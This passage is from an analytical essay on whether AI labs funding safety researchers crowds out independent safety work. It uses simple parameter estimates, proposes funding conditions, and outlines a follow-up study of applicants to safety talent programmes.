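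It is also a mistake to treat −1.1 as the answer just because nobody can rule it out, since it requires all three quantities to be at their worst. If each had a one in ten chance of being close to its worst value, and the three were unrelated, all three would be close to their worst one time in a thousand. They probably are related, since a field with few independents left may have both a high vI and a high h. That would make the real chance greater, though still well short of certain.

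Someone who assumes the worst about accepting lab money should also assume the worst about refusing it. If lab work crowds in independent work, refusing one unit of it could forgo 1.4 units of benefit. The two assumptions support opposite decisions, so worst-case reasoning can't settle which to make. Extra caution makes more sense when a loss would be permanent and waiting would do little harm. A lab can end a fellowship after one cohort, but a foundation may be unable to rebuild an evaluation group whose whole staff has left for a lab.

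### Decisions that don't need a precise figure

At the midpoint values for vI and h, lab work breaks even when d is (1 − 0.25) / 1.25, or 0.6. A funder often needs to know only whether d is above or below 0.6 for a particular post. It is well below 0.6 for posts that a lab fills with its own engineers, and well above 0.6 for a post that takes a nonprofit's only research lead if the nonprofit can't replace her.

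In less clear cases, changing the funding terms may be easier than measuring d. A lab can let outsiders choose the grantees and let the grantees publish without its approval. This should lower h, because the lab gains less influence from a larger share of the field, and it may raise vL if researchers report findings the lab would have preferred to keep quiet. If h falls from 0.25 to 0.1, the net effect at the midpoint rises from +0.375 to +0.525, and this gain of 0.15 is the same for any value of d.

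Outside selection does not automatically lower d as well. An expert panel may prefer applicants with good track records, who are also the most likely to have other grants. To reduce displacement, the panel could prioritize good proposals with no other funding, like those in the Alignment Project's queue. The lab could also delay a researcher's start until her nonprofit has found a successor, or pay for the search.

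A lab may refuse these terms and cancel the programme. At the midpoint, a condition that raises the net effect from +0.375 to +0.525 is still worth insisting on if the chance of cancellation is below about 29 per cent, since 0.71 × 0.525 is roughly 0.375. If the programme would do net harm without the condition, there is no reason to drop the condition.

### A study that could be done

A better estimate would combine what people expect beforehand with what happens afterwards. Several labs and training programmes could run one study together:

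1. Before they hear the result, applicants give the percentage chance that they will be in each kind of work in 18 months if the programme rejects them. They name any other offers or grants, and agree to a follow-up. An outside organisation dates the answers and keeps them from the selectors, so that nobody can improve her chances by exaggerating.
2. When the programme makes an offer, it registers its next choice and says whether it would otherwise leave the place empty. If the applicant has an employer, she can allow the researchers to ask it whether it would replace her, and with whom. Funders say what they would do with any grant that she gives up.
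3. The programme keeps every score and marks the near misses. Where selectors can't separate the last few applicants, they draw lots, as the Swiss National Science Foundation does with tied grant proposals.
4. Researchers follow accepted and rejected applicants for three years, along with the posts and grants that the accepted ones left behind. Those who classify the outcomes don't know who was accepted.

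Tracking the posts would correct the error in the fellowship example. The comparison of applicants showed a loss of 15 independent researchers, but the nonprofits' records would show that ten had left and five of them had been replaced. Tracking the grants would show whether the money from the five closed posts went to other safety work. Analysts could also check the registered percentages against what applicants went on to do. If rejected applicants who had put their chance of independent work at 40 per cent did it only 20 per cent of the time, analysts could correct older surveys for the same optimism.

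The study should report results separately for new graduates, experienced researchers and people with existing grants, because an average could hide the few hires that cause most of the harm. It would also need a different method for senior staff, because labs often approach them directly and there are no rejected applicants to follow. For each of these hires, researchers could record the alternatives at the time of the offer and then track the vacant post.

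Even if the work cost several times the $197,000 that GiveWell paid for its interviews, that would be a small fraction of the at least $70 million that has gone into safety talent programmes, by Thomas-Walters's count. An outside team should run it, with money from more than one source. The director of MATS said he would fund an independent evaluator of AI safety programmes himself if that were not an obvious conflict of interest.

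He was less keen on randomising places. He argued that mentors volunteer their time and want to choose whom they work with, and that the field shouldn't accept weaker cohorts or long waits for results when very capable AI may be only a few years away. That is a reasonable objection to a full lottery, but the study needs to randomise only between applicants who are nearly tied, and could work without randomising at all.

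A simpler version could start with old applications. Programmes already have the applicants' scores, and an analyst can often find out where people went from LinkedIn and conference proceedings. The programmes would first need the applicants' consent or another legal basis for reusing the data. Without registered alternatives or records from employers, the results would overstate or understate displacement in the ways described above, but they would be the first comparison of their kind. ML4Good has said it will aim to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.
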